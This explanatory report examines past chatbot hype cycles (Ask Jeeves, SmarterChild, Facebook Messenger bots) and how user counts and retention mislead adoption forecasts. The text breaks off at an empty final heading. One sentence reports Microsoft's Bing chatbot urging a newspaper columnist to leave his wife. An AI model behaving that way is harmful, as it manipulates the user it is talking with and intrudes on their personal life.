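# What past chatbot hype cycles reveal about forecasting the adoption of AI assistants

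## What a hype cycle is and how adoption is measured

A chatbot is software that answers a person in ordinary language, by text or speech. An assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa or OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a chatbot that helps with many kinds of tasks. Several times since the late 1990s, companies, investors and journalists have announced conversational software as the next great computing platform. Earlier examples include Ask Jeeves, a search site that took questions in plain English; SmarterChild, which chatted with people over instant messaging; the bots that businesses ran inside Facebook's Messenger app from 2016; Alexa and its smart speakers; automated customer service; and companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. The latest wave began in November 2022 with ChatGPT. ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text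 to produce language.

Most of the earlier announcements were wrong. In their first months, products that will last and products that will vanish look much the same. Both attract curious users, excited press coverage and competitors hurrying to copy them. Early enthusiasm is therefore little help in telling them apart, and forecasters need other evidence, above all about whether people come back. Instead, they have often relied on a general theory of how enthusiasm rises and falls, and on the user counts that companies choose to publish.

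### Gartner's curve

A hype cycle is a claimed pattern in which expectations of a technology soar, collapse and then recover as practical use grows. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research and consulting company Gartner, drew it as a curve in 1995, and the company still publishes new editions, including one for AI in 2026.

Gartner divides the curve into five stages. The first is the "innovation trigger", an event such as a technical breakthrough or a product launch that gets people talking. At the "peak of inflated expectations", more people use the product, but there is still more talk than proof that it can do what buyers need. Excitement fades in the "trough of disillusionment", as early users report poor performance and a low return on their money. On the "slope of enlightenment", some early users find benefits, and others begin to see how they might adapt the technology to their own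 organisations. On the "plateau of productivity", more users benefit and the technology becomes mainstream.

Some famous cases fit the hype cycle. The Economist, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), gave the example of the internet. Futurologists of the 1990s expected everyone to be doing all their shopping online within a couple of years. The market crashed in 2000 and 135 big dotcom companies failed, but the fibre-optic cable that telecoms firms had laid during the boom became the infrastructure of today's internet.

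The vertical axis of the hype curve shows expectations, as Gartner states, not the number of users. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) compares it with the older S-curve from innovation research, which plots how many people have adopted something. Adoption is slow at first, then rises quickly, then levels off. Shi and Herniman place most of the hype curve before the S-curve begins. The S-curve has little or no predictive power before anyone has adopted the product, and users of the hype curve have never agreed on whether its height represents expectation or only visibility.

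Chatbots also don't fit the hype cycle's usual order, in which excitement comes before adoption. ChatGPT was a free website that people could use the day it opened, so excitement and use rose together.

### Do technologies follow it?

Expectations sometimes boom and bust. Shi and Herniman cite a study by Alkemade and Suurs (2012), who examined several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three fuels they followed. That finding doesn't establish whether the whole curve is regular enough to use for forecasting.

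Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined how Gartner treated the 46 technologies in its reports on the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009. For three technologies (tidal power, solar photovoltaics and a method of generating electricity from gasified fuel), they also compared the reports with outside data, using counts of news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure interest. They wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own records for evidence of hype cycles and again found results that did not match the company's reports. They suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing life-cycle models, without necessarily keeping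 the hype cycle itself. Because the two papers share an author and the same 46 technologies, they are roughly one test of one sector, and energy projects take far longer to build than chatbots do.

In 2016 Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures, reviewed twenty years of Gartner's charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* and concluded that the predictions had held up "not that well." The Economist extended his work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go all the way from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again. If rising again means reaching wide adoption, the two figures together imply that only about half of technologies enter the trough at all. Cloud computing, solar power and social media grew more or less steadily. Enthusiasm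 for Web3 and for a 3D printer in every home gave way to panic and had not recovered.

The Economist's figures are uncertain. The article gives no sample size and no rule for deciding when a technology counts as widely adopted, and it quotes the business scholar Ethan Mollick calling the underlying material "vibe-based data". Gartner's analysts place technologies on the chart by judgement and remove some to make room for new ones, so a technology's disappearance from the chart does not prove that it failed. Still, all the counts suggest that technologies more often fail to recover from a slump than go on to succeed. People who know the curve tend to make the mistake of reading a slump as a stage on the way to success.

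A slump in expectations does not show that use is falling. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that in August 2024 Gartner placed generative AI, which includes ChatGPT, past the peak of the hype cycle and on its way into the trough. That year The Economist cited Census Bureau data showing that the share of American companies using AI to produce goods and services had slipped from 5.4% to 5.1%, and offered "easy come, easy go" as a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle. By December 2026, a quarter of American businesses were using AI, according to the bureau's surveys as reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The surveys may not have asked exactly the same question throughout, but a dip of 0.3 percentage points was still a poor basis for a forecast.

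### How the excitement over ChatGPT arose

Hype has causes other than a product's merits. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) traced these causes for ChatGPT by reading the websites of six leading chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles. Most of this material dates from between November 2022 and August 2024.

Bareis found four recurring themes. First, companies presented language models as sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's landing page invited visitors to "Ask me anything", although the early program could not look anything up and produced likely sequences of words from its training. Journalists and users then focused on the chatbots' uncanny behavior, most famously when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a Times columnist to leave his wife. The third theme was a race between technology giants. The Times promoted this story more than the executives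 did, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes worried him. The last theme came from the open letters of 2023, which called for a pause in training more powerful systems and warned of human extinction. In Bareis's view, these warnings drew attention to chatbots just as praise did.

This account explains attention better than use. Bareis interpreted texts, took press coverage from a single newspaper and acknowledges leaving out investment and stock-market data. A deeper limit for forecasters is that Bareis defines hype as the staging and circulation of a promised value that is exaggerated and implausible. Using that definition means assuming that the promise was too large, which is what a forecaster in early 2023 needed to find out. The comparison with Meta's BlenderBot is more useful. Meta released that chatbot three months before ChatGPT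 came out and shut it down after it gave wrong answers. ChatGPT also gave wrong answers, but Bareis attributes its different reception to OpenAI's readiness to release it anyway, the way the company framed it, and a chat window that made the program feel like a playful companion. These factors can explain why people tried ChatGPT, but not why they would still be using it a year later.

### What the user counts count

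*Adoption* is the share of people or firms that use a product at all within a stated period. The length of the period matters, because someone who tried a chatbot once in the spring counts as an adopter in a survey about the past year but not in one about the past week. It also matters whether a survey counts people or firms, because a firm of a thousand people may count as an adopter when one clerk drafts letters with ChatGPT.

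*Intensity* is how much users use the product, measured in messages, days or hours. The average can be misleading. If ten people send one message a week and an eleventh sends 200, the average is about 19, but nobody sends close to that many. A rise in messages can also be a bad sign if people are repeating themselves because the answers were poor.

Companies most often publish *weekly active users*, the number of accounts or devices that used a product at least once in a week. This can be higher or lower than the number of people using it. A person who uses both a work account and a personal one counts twice, while a family of four sharing one smart speaker may count once. Someone who asks one idle question also counts the same as someone who uses the product for forty hours of work.

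Cumulative sign-ups and devices sold are also popular figures, but neither measures current use. Cumulative sign-ups cannot fall, even if every user has left. Devices sold include speakers that are no longer used, their replacements and additional speakers in the same household.

A *cohort* is all the users who started in the same period, and *retention* is the share of them who are still active after a stated time. If 1,000 people sign up in one week and 300 of them use the product four weeks later, four-week retention is 30%. Retention comes closest to what a forecaster wants to know, but it can mislead. The interval has to suit the task, since a program that helps with tax returns will have very low weekly retention and may still be essential every April. Early cohorts are full of enthusiasts, so their retention can overstate how many users will stay once the general public starts using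 the product. Billing records also count subscribers who have stopped using the product but forgotten to cancel, so retention should be measured from usage logs.

### From retention to the number of users

A simple model shows why retention matters so much. Suppose that a fixed share *r* of this week's users come back next week, and that *N* new users arrive every week. Then

users next week = *r* × users this week + *N*.

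The total stops growing when the number who leave each week equals the number who arrive. If the settled total is *U*, the leavers number (1 − *r*) × *U*, so that

*U* = *N* / (1 − *r*).

Suppose two products each attract 100,000 new users a week, but one keeps 50% of its users from week to week and the other keeps 90%. The first settles at 100,000 / 0.5 = 200,000 users and the second at 100,000 / 0.1 = 1,000,000.

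| Week | Sign-ups to date | Active users at 50% retention | Active users at 90% retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 190,000 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 187,500 | 343,900 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 199,800 | 651,300 |
| 52 | 5,200,000 | 200,000 | 995,800 |

The two products have the same figures in the first week and the same number of sign-ups all year. A company with the weaker product could truthfully announce five million sign-ups on its first anniversary while having 200,000 users.

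The count of active users can also mislead, because heavy publicity can make up for poor retention. A product that keeps only half its users each week will still reach a million if 500,000 new people arrive every week. If the publicity stops and no one new arrives, four weeks later that product has 62,500 users left, while one that started from the same million with 90% retention has about 656,000. Hype mostly affects *N*, the number of new users each week, so forecasters who extrapolate from early totals assume, usually without saying so, that new users will keep arriving.

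Real products depart from the model because some users are more likely to leave than others, while the model gives everyone the same chance of leaving, whether they arrived last week or last year. In a cohort of 100,000 newcomers, for example, 80,000 might be casual visitors with a 40% chance of returning in any week, and 20,000 might have found a real use for the product and have a 98% chance. After one week 51,600 are left, which resembles the weaker product in the table. After four weeks only about 20,500 remain, but nine in ten of them are committed users, and the cohort keeps 92% of its members the following week. The retention curve has flattened because most of the people likely to leave have already left.

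This can cause a large forecasting error. Putting the first week's 51.6% into the formula would predict a settled total of about 207,000 users. Calculating the two groups separately gives 133,000 casual users and 1,000,000 committed ones, although the committed group would take years to build up. It is just as easy to overestimate how many new users stay. Once that product has matured, about 91% of all its users in a given week return the next, and a company could publish that figure while nearly half of each new cohort left within days. Forecasters need the retention curve for each cohort, especially the level at which it flattens. A product can last on a steady stream of newcomers if its curve flattens at 20%, but not if the curve keeps falling towards zero, even after a good launch.

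### Four meanings of success

Retention measures only part of what people mean when they ask whether a chatbot succeeded. They may mean that someone still runs the product. They may mean that users keep the habit, whether with the same product or a successor; people kept typing whole questions into search boxes after Ask Jeeves lost its fame. They may also mean that revenue covers the cost of serving users, or that outside developers build on the product, as the term "platform" implies.

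One of these outcomes often occurs without the others. Millions of households kept asking Alexa for music and kitchen timers while Amazon lost money on the devices. Character.AI, a companion service, went bankrupt in October 2026 while people were still talking to its characters. Developers respond to the size of an announced audience, so they can arrive before users have formed a habit. In 2016, they built thousands of bots for Messenger users who had not yet shown that they wanted them.

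## Ask Jeeves and SmarterChild: conversational services of the dot-com years

Conversational software reached millions of people long before Facebook opened Messenger to bots. Ask Jeeves and SmarterChild both grew quickly around the turn of the century, and both relied on answers that staff had prepared. Ask Jeeves lost money despite making tens of millions of dollars a year from advertisers, and SmarterChild had almost no revenue.

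### How Ask Jeeves answered a question

Garrett Gruener, a venture capitalist, and David Warthen, a software developer, launched the Ask Jeeves website in April 1997 with a cartoon butler as its mascot. Search engines of the time matched keywords and often returned hundreds of pages, and Gruener wanted something closer to a hotel concierge.

Ask Jeeves' *Prospectus* (1999), written for investors before the company's stock-market listing, describes how the service worked. Software identified the words in a question, analysed its grammar and rearranged it into a standard form. It then looked for a match among "question templates" that editors had written. "Who is the king of Siam?" would match the template "Who is the head of state of Thailand?" The site showed the visitor a short list of templates, and clicking on the closest one opened a page elsewhere on the web that an editor had chosen.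 Results from several ordinary search engines appeared below the list, in case no template fitted.

Ask Jeeves claimed to have more than 7 million answers in 1999, up from 30,000 two years earlier. According to the magazine ONLINE (2000), they came from several thousand templates, each with a blank and a list of 50 to 5,000 items that could fill it. A template about the weather in a city, for instance, could cover every city on its list.

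The magazine's reviewer, Chris Sherman, tried three factual questions, and the templates failed on all of them. When he asked who Ehud Barak was, the site suggested a spelling mistake and offered "Hued Bark", though Barak had just become Israel's prime minister. When he asked when Beijing was founded, it proposed a restaurant finder and a guide to the city's nightlife. The third question was how many chromosomes humans have. The attached search engines did find answers to the Barak and chromosome questions. Three questions are a very small test, and Sherman chose two of them to be hard, but the number of human chromosomes is in any biology textbook.

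### Why the editors grew costly

Ask Jeeves designed its service around an estimate that 20% of questions account for about 80% of what people ask. Suppose people ask 100 different questions a total of 1,000 times. The 20 common ones come up 800 times, or 40 times each, and the other 80 come up 200 times, or 2.5 times each. Once editors have answered the common questions, the same amount of work on a rare one helps only one-sixteenth as many visitors.

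The web also kept changing, so editors had to check that old links still worked and led to suitable pages. The company quoted an estimate that the web was growing by 1.5 million pages a day. As the database grew into the millions, some answers became less relevant, according to Search Engine Watch's *Happy Birthday, Ask Jeeves!* (2003).

The company had told investors that each subject would take less work once editors had built up a stock of questions and phrases. Its accounts partly support this. The cost of running the public site, mostly pay for the people who prepared and maintained content, rose from $46,000 in the first quarter of 1998 to $699,000 a year later. But the site's revenue rose from $15,000 to $1.06 million over the same period, and had covered those costs since late 1998. The corporate service was losing money. Its editors spent three to five months writing a separate set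 of templates for each client's website, and the service cost $823,000 in early 1999 but brought in $73,000.

Stephen Arnold, a search analyst, later blamed "the brutal costs of human editors" for the company's decision to buy Direct Hit, a search engine that ranked pages automatically by popularity. Arnold was writing from memory in ArnoldIT's *Ask and You Shall Receive No Traffic* (2008), and the early accounts suggest the costs were less severe. The company could afford editors for its public site while advertising boomed, and it was spending far more on sales and marketing ($2.7 million in that same quarter). But the editors could not keep up with rivals whose software covered every subject at once.

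### More users, fewer questions each

Ask Jeeves went public at $14 a share in July 1999. Its shares rose 364% on the first day of trading, according to SlashGear's *What Happened To Ask Jeeves?*, and later peaked at $190.50. An InternetNews investment column, *Ask Jeeves, IPO Questions Here*, listed drawbacks including that Ask Jeeves was "too simple", gave basic answers and had little to keep rivals out. Traffick's *Move Over, Exclamation Point, Here Comes Ask Jeeves* said that practically any search engine could copy its approach, but also described "a vast, pent-up demand" for it.

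Ask Jeeves warned investors that visitors might try the service once or twice and then go back to ordinary search engines. It published no retention figures to show whether they did, but it reported counts of users and questions in its prospectus and in its annual reports for 2000 and 2001, Ask Jeeves' *Form 10-K/A* (2001) and Ask Jeeves' *Form 10-K* (2002). Dividing questions by users gives a rough measure of how much the average user relied on the service.

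| Date | Users in the month | Questions a day | Questions per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 1999 | 1.9 million | nearly 1 million | about 16 |
| December 1999 | 5.3 million | 2.6 million | about 15 |
| December 2000 | 11.9 million | 3.7 million (later restated as 3 million) | about 10 (or 8) |
| December 2001 | 15.7 million | 3.2 million | about 6 |

The last column is approximate because the user and question counts come from different systems and the restatement for December 2000 is large. Still, questions per user clearly fell during 2001. On the restated figures, the number of users grew by a third while the number of questions grew by about 7%. Anyone following only the headline user count would have missed that the service was becoming less important to its users.

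Ask Jeeves's revenue depended more on advertisers than on the number of users. It fell 30.5%, from about $96 million in 2000 to $66.5 million in 2001, as the dot-com crash cut advertising budgets, even though the number of users was still rising. The company lost $425 million in 2001, and its shares fell to 86 cents in 2002, according to Mental Floss' *Why Everyone Stopped Asking Jeeves*.

### Google and the removal of the butler

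By September 2001 Google had become Ask Jeeves's main competitor. That month Ask Jeeves bought Teoma, a start-up whose software ranked web pages automatically, so that visitors could also run ordinary keyword searches. The price was $1.67 million in cash, plus options and warrants, according to Reuters' *Ask Jeeves Acquires Teoma Technologies*.

Google was not obviously better than Ask Jeeves at answering questions. Kwok, Etzioni and Weld complained in *Scaling Question Answering to the Web* that both Google and Ask Jeeves made it "surprisingly tedious" to find simple facts. But Google could handle a query on any subject, in keywords or in sentences, without an editor having anticipated it. Ask Jeeves had attracted visitors by promising to answer questions, and that reputation now put off people who wanted to search by keyword. When it relaunched its site with Teoma's technology, one of its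 managers acknowledged in InternetNews' *Upgraded Ask.com Seeks Everyday Searchers* that people believed it couldn't handle keyword searches.

Five years after its founding, Google had about a third of the search market and Ask Jeeves had about 3%. Ask Jeeves's audience was still growing at the end of 2001, so Google seems to have won mostly new searches at first and Ask Jeeves's existing users only later. Ask Jeeves made its first annual profit in 2003, largely by showing ads that Google supplied. SlashGear reported that these ads at one point provided 70% of Ask Jeeves's revenue.

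Barry Diller's company IAC bought Ask Jeeves in 2005 for $1.85 billion, renamed it Ask.com and removed the butler in February 2006. Jeeves later returned to the British site for seven years. In 2008 IAC cut staff and announced a new focus on women. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered search since 1996, responded with an obituary for the service, *Obit*, in Search Engine Land. He observed that fading search engines level off at a small share of searches and stay there without further work, because old links and browser toolbars keep sending people to them.

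Ask.com gave up its own search technology in November 2010. Liedtke (2010), in *Ask.com laying off 130 workers in search retreat*, reported that about 130 engineers lost their jobs, from a workforce of about 400. In a blog post quoted in eWeek's *Ask.com to Lay Off 130 Workers, Close 2 Offices*, Doug Leeds, the president of its American business, blamed the "huge capital investment" that web search required. The site ran on another company's results for another fifteen years, until IAC closed it on 1 May 2026. TechRadar's *Ask Jeeves quietly shuts down after nearly three decades* (2026) compared it with ChatGPT and Gemini, but they are alike only in having a box where people type their questions. Ask Jeeves lasted a long time, but its history shows that survival can be a poor measure of success.

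### How SmarterChild worked

Timothy Kay, Robert Hoffer and Peter Levitan founded ActiveBuddy in January 2000 and had raised $4 million from investors by February. They wanted to put a program inside instant messaging services, which people used to send short typed messages to a list of friends, or "buddies". Its largest audience was on AOL Instant Messenger (AIM), where anyone could add the program, called SmarterChild, to their buddy list from June 2001 and write to it as they would to a friend.

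*SmarterChild*, Hsu's (2025) history for the Computer History Museum, explains how the chatbot worked. It searched each message for keywords that matched patterns its staff had written, and it stored details such as the user's name. When a word was ambiguous, it asked for clarification. Someone who asked about "Java", for example, had to choose between the coffee, the island and the programming language. The program then sent a scripted reply, adding a stock price or weather report where necessary. If it found no match, it could turn the user's words into a question, as the chatbot Eliza had done in the 1960s. ActiveBuddy's engineers built a programming language for this work that was simple enough for the writing staff, who included schoolteachers, book publishers and a rock musician.

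ActiveBuddy's founders and staff recalled their work on SmarterChild in The A.V. Club's *The oral history of Radiohead’s GooglyMinotaur, a chatbot ahead of its time*, named after a bot the company made to promote one of the band's albums. The company logged every message that SmarterChild could not handle, sorted the log by frequency and wrote replies to the most common ones. As at Ask Jeeves, the earliest replies helped the most. But small talk is far more repetitive than factual questions, and one joke can answer thousands of different insults, so each reply went further than a factual answer would have. Kay recalled that nearly every newcomer asked for the menu, tried the weather or the sports scores, and then swore at the program. One employee spent a weekend writing comebacks, such as "Are all humans so crude?", and Kay dated the surge in traffic to their release.

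### How many people used it

The best usage figures for SmarterChild date from mid-2002, when ActiveBuddy's chief executive, Steve Klein, gave them to a trade reporter for InternetNews' *ActiveBuddy Retires SmarterChild on AIM*. Klein said SmarterChild had reached 8 million different screen names by May, with more than 1 million users a week and well over 4.5 million messages a day.

The 8 million is a cumulative total, so about one name in eight was active in a given week. Active users wrote a lot, roughly 30 messages a week each by the daily figure, if Klein was counting only one side of the conversation. Eight million names in eleven months is about 170,000 new ones a week, so if everyone had tried the bot for one week and left, it would have had about 170,000 weekly users. Under the simple model in the previous section, about 83% of users would have to return from one week to the next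 to keep the weekly total at a million. People were plainly coming back, though the 83% is a crude estimate because arrivals were uneven and one person could have several screen names.

Later claims are larger and inconsistent with each other. A 2003 New York Times article, cited by The A.V. Club, put the peak at 250,000 people a day, in line with Klein's weekly figure. Shawn Carolan, an investor, later spoke of more than 17 million users and a billion queries a month. A billion a month is about 33 million a day, which is seven times Klein's figure and would require each of the 250,000 people to send about 130 messages a day. The 17 million could be a later cumulative total, but the billion is harder to explain. Hoffer recalled that SmarterChild made up 5% of all instant-messaging traffic and had a bigger daily audience than *The Simpsons*, which drew many millions of viewers. Klein also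 had a product to promote, but he was at least describing usage at the time.

### What they used it for

ActiveBuddy had built SmarterChild to supply information. Hsu reports that the company found 97% of users, many of them teenagers, were chatting for fun, and filed their conversations under "inane chat". It is unclear how the company sorted users or in which months. Still, the finding fits what ActiveBuddy's writers remembered from the logs, which were full of insults and sexual propositions, with some philosophical questions and messages from lonely people.

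If the 97% figure held in 2002, only about 30,000 of SmarterChild's million weekly users were using it as the founders had intended. The rest wanted amusement or company. That demand was real, but it was for a different product, which ActiveBuddy had no way to sell.

ActiveBuddy at one point offered SmarterChild as a subscription for $10 a year. The service had millions of registered names, but Kay remembered only about 20 people signing up, and the company refunded them. Kay didn't say how long the offer lasted or how widely ActiveBuddy advertised it, so this is weak evidence, though so few sign-ups still suggest that little demand existed for a paid version. Promotional bots for films and bands brought in some money but "never really paid the bills". Kay described SmarterChild itself as having lots of traffic and no revenue.

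### Why it left AOL

In the summer of 2002 ActiveBuddy withdrew SmarterChild from AIM, where the vast majority of its users were. Klein gave InternetNews several reasons. Staff had to monitor the bot, which distracted a small company whose business was selling bot-making software. SmarterChild was also far more popular than the bots that clients such as the magazine ELLEgirl had paid for, so ActiveBuddy was competing with its own customers. And SmarterChild had served its purpose as a demonstration, since the company was due to release its tools to outside developers within weeks.

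These reasons are plausible but seem incomplete. A free bot that is better than the paid ones can make them harder to sell, and because some users were children, monitoring conversations would have been a serious duty. But Klein also admitted that the work wasn't "breaking our backs", and the company left SmarterChild running on MSN Messenger and the web.

Kay gave a different explanation in 2016. He said AOL had carried the bot free for a year and then wanted money, and that ActiveBuddy took it down because AOL would not sign an extension. Hoffer remembered the original deal as permanent, but the dates fit Kay's account better, because the bot launched in June 2001 and was removed about a year later. ActiveBuddy was about to sell messaging software, so it would also have had good reason not to quarrel publicly with the largest messaging network. AOL's terms were probably the immediate cause,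 and Klein's reasons explain why ActiveBuddy did not fight harder. AOL later let SmarterChild return without subscriptions.

### The sale to Microsoft and the investor in Siri

ActiveBuddy turned towards customer-service bots for large companies and renamed itself Colloquis. Microsoft bought it in 2006. Hoffer put the price at $50 million, while the RHS Alumni Association's profile *Robert Hoffer* gives $46 million. Microsoft's later voice assistant, Cortana, did not use Colloquis's technology.

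SmarterChild had more influence on Carolan, whose firm, Menlo Ventures, backed the start-up Siri. Siri raised $8.5 million in its first funding round in October 2008, according to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010). Carolan later said that SmarterChild had proved there was consumer demand for chatbots. That was a fair reading of the usage figures, although most of the demand had been for banter and Siri was meant to get things done. Siri's backers also never had to work out how to charge for an assistant, the problem that defeated ActiveBuddy, because Apple bought Siri in 2010 and included it with the iPhone.

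### What a forecaster in 2002 could have concluded

There was fairly strong evidence that millions of people would type to a program in ordinary language, and that many would come back the next week, with little more than word of mouth to bring them. The evidence that people would rely on an assistant for information was much weaker. It consisted of perhaps 3% of SmarterChild's users and a growing Ask Jeeves audience that asked fewer questions each year. The founders' confidence added little to this evidence. Hoffer told Howdy's *Talkabot Talks* (2016) that they had been certain because they used the web and instant messaging heavily, which made them unlike most people at the time.

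Forecasters should have been pessimistic about the business prospects of any company using the same methods. Each new subject needed more writing, users wouldn't pay, and advertising revenue could fall by nearly a third in a year when the audience grew. But they had no reason to extend that pessimism permanently to all conversational software, because no one could tell from either company's accounts what would happen if a program no longer needed people to write its replies. Few forecasters in 2002 had grounds to predict when that would be possible.

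Hoffer had argued inside ActiveBuddy that the company should grow to a few hundred million users before looking for a business model. Other internet companies later got rich that way. But ActiveBuddy reached its users through AOL, which by Hoffer's account never made any money from instant messaging, and the plan required AOL to keep carrying ActiveBuddy's traffic for free.

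## Facebook's Messenger bots and its assistant M, 2015 to 2018

SmarterChild had depended on AOL, which gave it little lasting support, but in 2016 the owners of messaging networks began trying to attract bots. At a developer conference on 12 April, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that businesses could build bots inside Messenger. Facebook was already testing its own Messenger assistant, M, which combined software with human workers.

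### Why the industry expected bots to replace apps

According to the Tow Center's *Facebook*, the company's two messaging services, WhatsApp and Messenger, had 1.6 billion monthly accounts between them by September 2015, compared with 1.49 billion on its social network. The combined figure counts many people twice because they had both apps, but Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Facebook Welcomes ‘Chat Bots’ to Its Messenger App*, reported that Messenger alone had 900 million monthly users by the time bots launched in April 2016.

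A bot inside an app that people already used seemed to save them the trouble of installing another one. Dale (2016) wrote in *The return of the chatbots* that nobody would need to download, install and open an app just to order a pizza. According to Digiday's *Facebook hopes its chatbots get you spending ‘way more than you want’*, Zuckerberg ordered flowers from 1-800-Flowers on stage and said customers would not have to install anything or enter a card number.

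Microsoft had endorsed the idea in March. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told developers that building this kind of intelligence into computers could have "as profound an impact as the previous platform shifts", meaning the graphical interface, the web and the touchscreen (Microsoft transcript, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson*, 2016). The television station KSDK reported a blunter line from the same event: "Bots are the new apps." Facebook and Microsoft both had a commercial reason to hope bots would replace apps, because Apple and Google controlled the main app stores.

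China seemed to show that the idea worked. Businesses had opened more than 8 million "official accounts" on WeChat, a messaging app that people there also used to pay for things, read the news and order food. But Grover (2016), who had worked on WeChat, drew the opposite lesson in *Conversational UIs*. Early official accounts asked customers to type numbers, as on a telephone hotline. WeChat then added many features, including some that made the accounts better at conversation, but the most successful had little to do with chat: fixed menus, web pages that opened inside the app, and built-in login and payment.

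Grover counted more than 73 taps in the pizza order that Microsoft had chosen to advertise its bot-building tools. Ordering from Pizza Hut's WeChat account took 16, including six to enter a PIN. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Microsoft's example was a promotional mock-up and Pizza Hut's account was a working shop, and most of the 73 taps were presumably letters typed on a keyboard.

### How a bot handled a request

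The more capable bots of 2016 worked in three steps. First, software sorted the customer's message into one of a short list of *intents*, such as finding a product, tracking an order or returning an item. It chose the intent whose example sentences, written by the developer, most resembled the message. Next, the bot picked out the details that the intent required, such as a size or a colour, and asked for any that were missing. Finally, it looked up the answer and sent a reply that the developer had scripted.

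Lee wrote in *Chatbots were the next big thing in 2016* that the vast majority of bots followed a decision tree and looked for particular keywords, much as SmarterChild had done.

Suppose a customer writes to a clothing shop's bot, "I'm looking for a black dress under $100." The bot classifies this as a product search and records the item, colour and maximum price. It asks for the missing size, and the customer answers "10". The bot then searches the shop's catalogue and sends pictures of five dresses.

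The customer now writes, "I like the second one, but does it come with sleeves, and would it get here before Saturday?" To interpret "the second one", the bot needs a record of the order in which it showed the dresses. It has no blank for sleeves, because the developer did not think of them. The closest intent to the question about Saturday is tracking an order. If the words "get here" lead the bot to select that intent, it asks for an order number, which the customer does not have. If no intent fits well enough, it apologises for not understanding. A shop assistant could answer in one sentence, and a web page would show the sleeves in the photograph and the delivery date beside the price.

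Dale, a specialist in language technology, recognised the design from the automated telephone systems of the early 2000s, which also apologised and accepted only a narrow set of answers. The largest companies were still working towards systems that could keep track of what had already been said.

Small error rates also add up over a conversation. If a bot interprets nine messages in ten correctly, and a purchase takes six messages, it completes the purchase without a mistake only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Buttons reduce errors because each one has a fixed meaning, but they limit the customer to choices the developer foresaw.

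### Bot counts and actual use

On 1 July, Facebook announced in *Bots for Messenger* (Rosenberg, 2016) that developers had launched more than 11,000 bots in under three months. Facebook also reported that over 23,000 developers had signed up for the bot-building service of Wit.ai, a start-up it owned. Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, put the number of new developers since April, when Messenger opened to bots, at 1,500, so most of the 23,000 had signed up earlier. Dale, however, took all of them to have joined since April.

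Messenger had 200,000 active bots by December 2017, according to Social Media Today, which added that few saw significant use. It did not define "active" or give usage figures, so the claim about low use is a trade journalist's judgement. Facebook could have settled the question by publishing how many people used bots each month and what share came back. In July 2016, Digital Commerce 360 noted that the company had not disclosed how many consumers were using bots for purchases or customer service.

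Facebook offered success stories. A bot for the video game Call of Duty exchanged more than 6 million chats in its first 24 hours, and the National Basketball Association's bot had over 350,000 interactions during the 2016 finals and draft. Both bots were tied to short events, and Facebook did not say how many people returned. Shops on the Shopify platform sent nearly 200,000 order updates a day through Messenger. Customers may have found these updates useful, but they could receive them without having a conversation. The updates also averaged only about 12 per day for each of the more than 16,000 merchants.

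A few small companies reported better results. SnapTravel, a hotel-booking service run partly by people, said it had brought in $1 million in revenue through Messenger, according to AdExchanger. Epytom, a bot that sent daily advice on what to wear, said 65% of its users were still active after three weeks. Both figures are self-reported, and Epytom's early users were probably unusually keen. Still, they suggest that a bot with one narrow job could keep people using it.

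The number of bots was a poor guide to demand because bots were so easy to build. It mostly reflected how many businesses thought the experiment was worth a few days' work. Lee, who worked at the marketing-software company HubSpot, wrote that a competent developer could make a basic bot in minutes. Companies also built bots for reasons other than customer demand. Pam Scheideler, whose advertising agency built one for Taco Bell, said people added "bot" to things because it sounded cool and made them feel futuristic.

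### The 70% failure rate

In February 2017 news sites began reporting that Facebook's bots had a "70% failure rate". The figure came from an article by Cory Weinberg in The Information, a subscription news site, about changes to Messenger and M. Weinberg wrote that Facebook had spent two years trying to bring shopping into Messenger "with little success". Facebook now planned to put buttons into conversations between friends when its software predicted that they wanted to book a table or buy tickets.

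Other outlets repeated the number. MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* said that the bots as a group could fulfil only 30% of requests without human help, and that Facebook had not responded in time to confirm the story. Dice's *Bots* said the result came from testing, but misprinted "without human agents" as "with human agents".

The 70% was a share of requests, and "failure" meant that the software could not finish the job alone. Some of those customers may still have got what they wanted from a person. Later versions of the claim lost this meaning. Lee wrote that 70% of the more than 100,000 bots on Messenger were failing to fulfil simple requests, which turned a share of requests into a share of bots. Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot* attributed the announcement to Facebook.

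The outlets that repeated the figure did not say which bots the tests covered, how many requests they included or who ran them. A few busy bots could dominate such a total, and experimental bots could lower it. It is also unclear whether requests to M counted, although Weinberg wrote that both M and outside companies' bots struggled without human help.

The meaning of "request" matters just as much. If it meant a single message, the software was very poor. If it meant a whole task that took six messages, a 30% success rate would be consistent with understanding about 82% of messages correctly. That rate could be useful where trained staff were ready to take over the rest, as in a support centre, but it was much less useful to a shop that had promised an automatic sales assistant.

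The figure is good evidence that bots often needed help, but forecasters should not have treated 70% as a measurement of the whole platform.

### Why brands left

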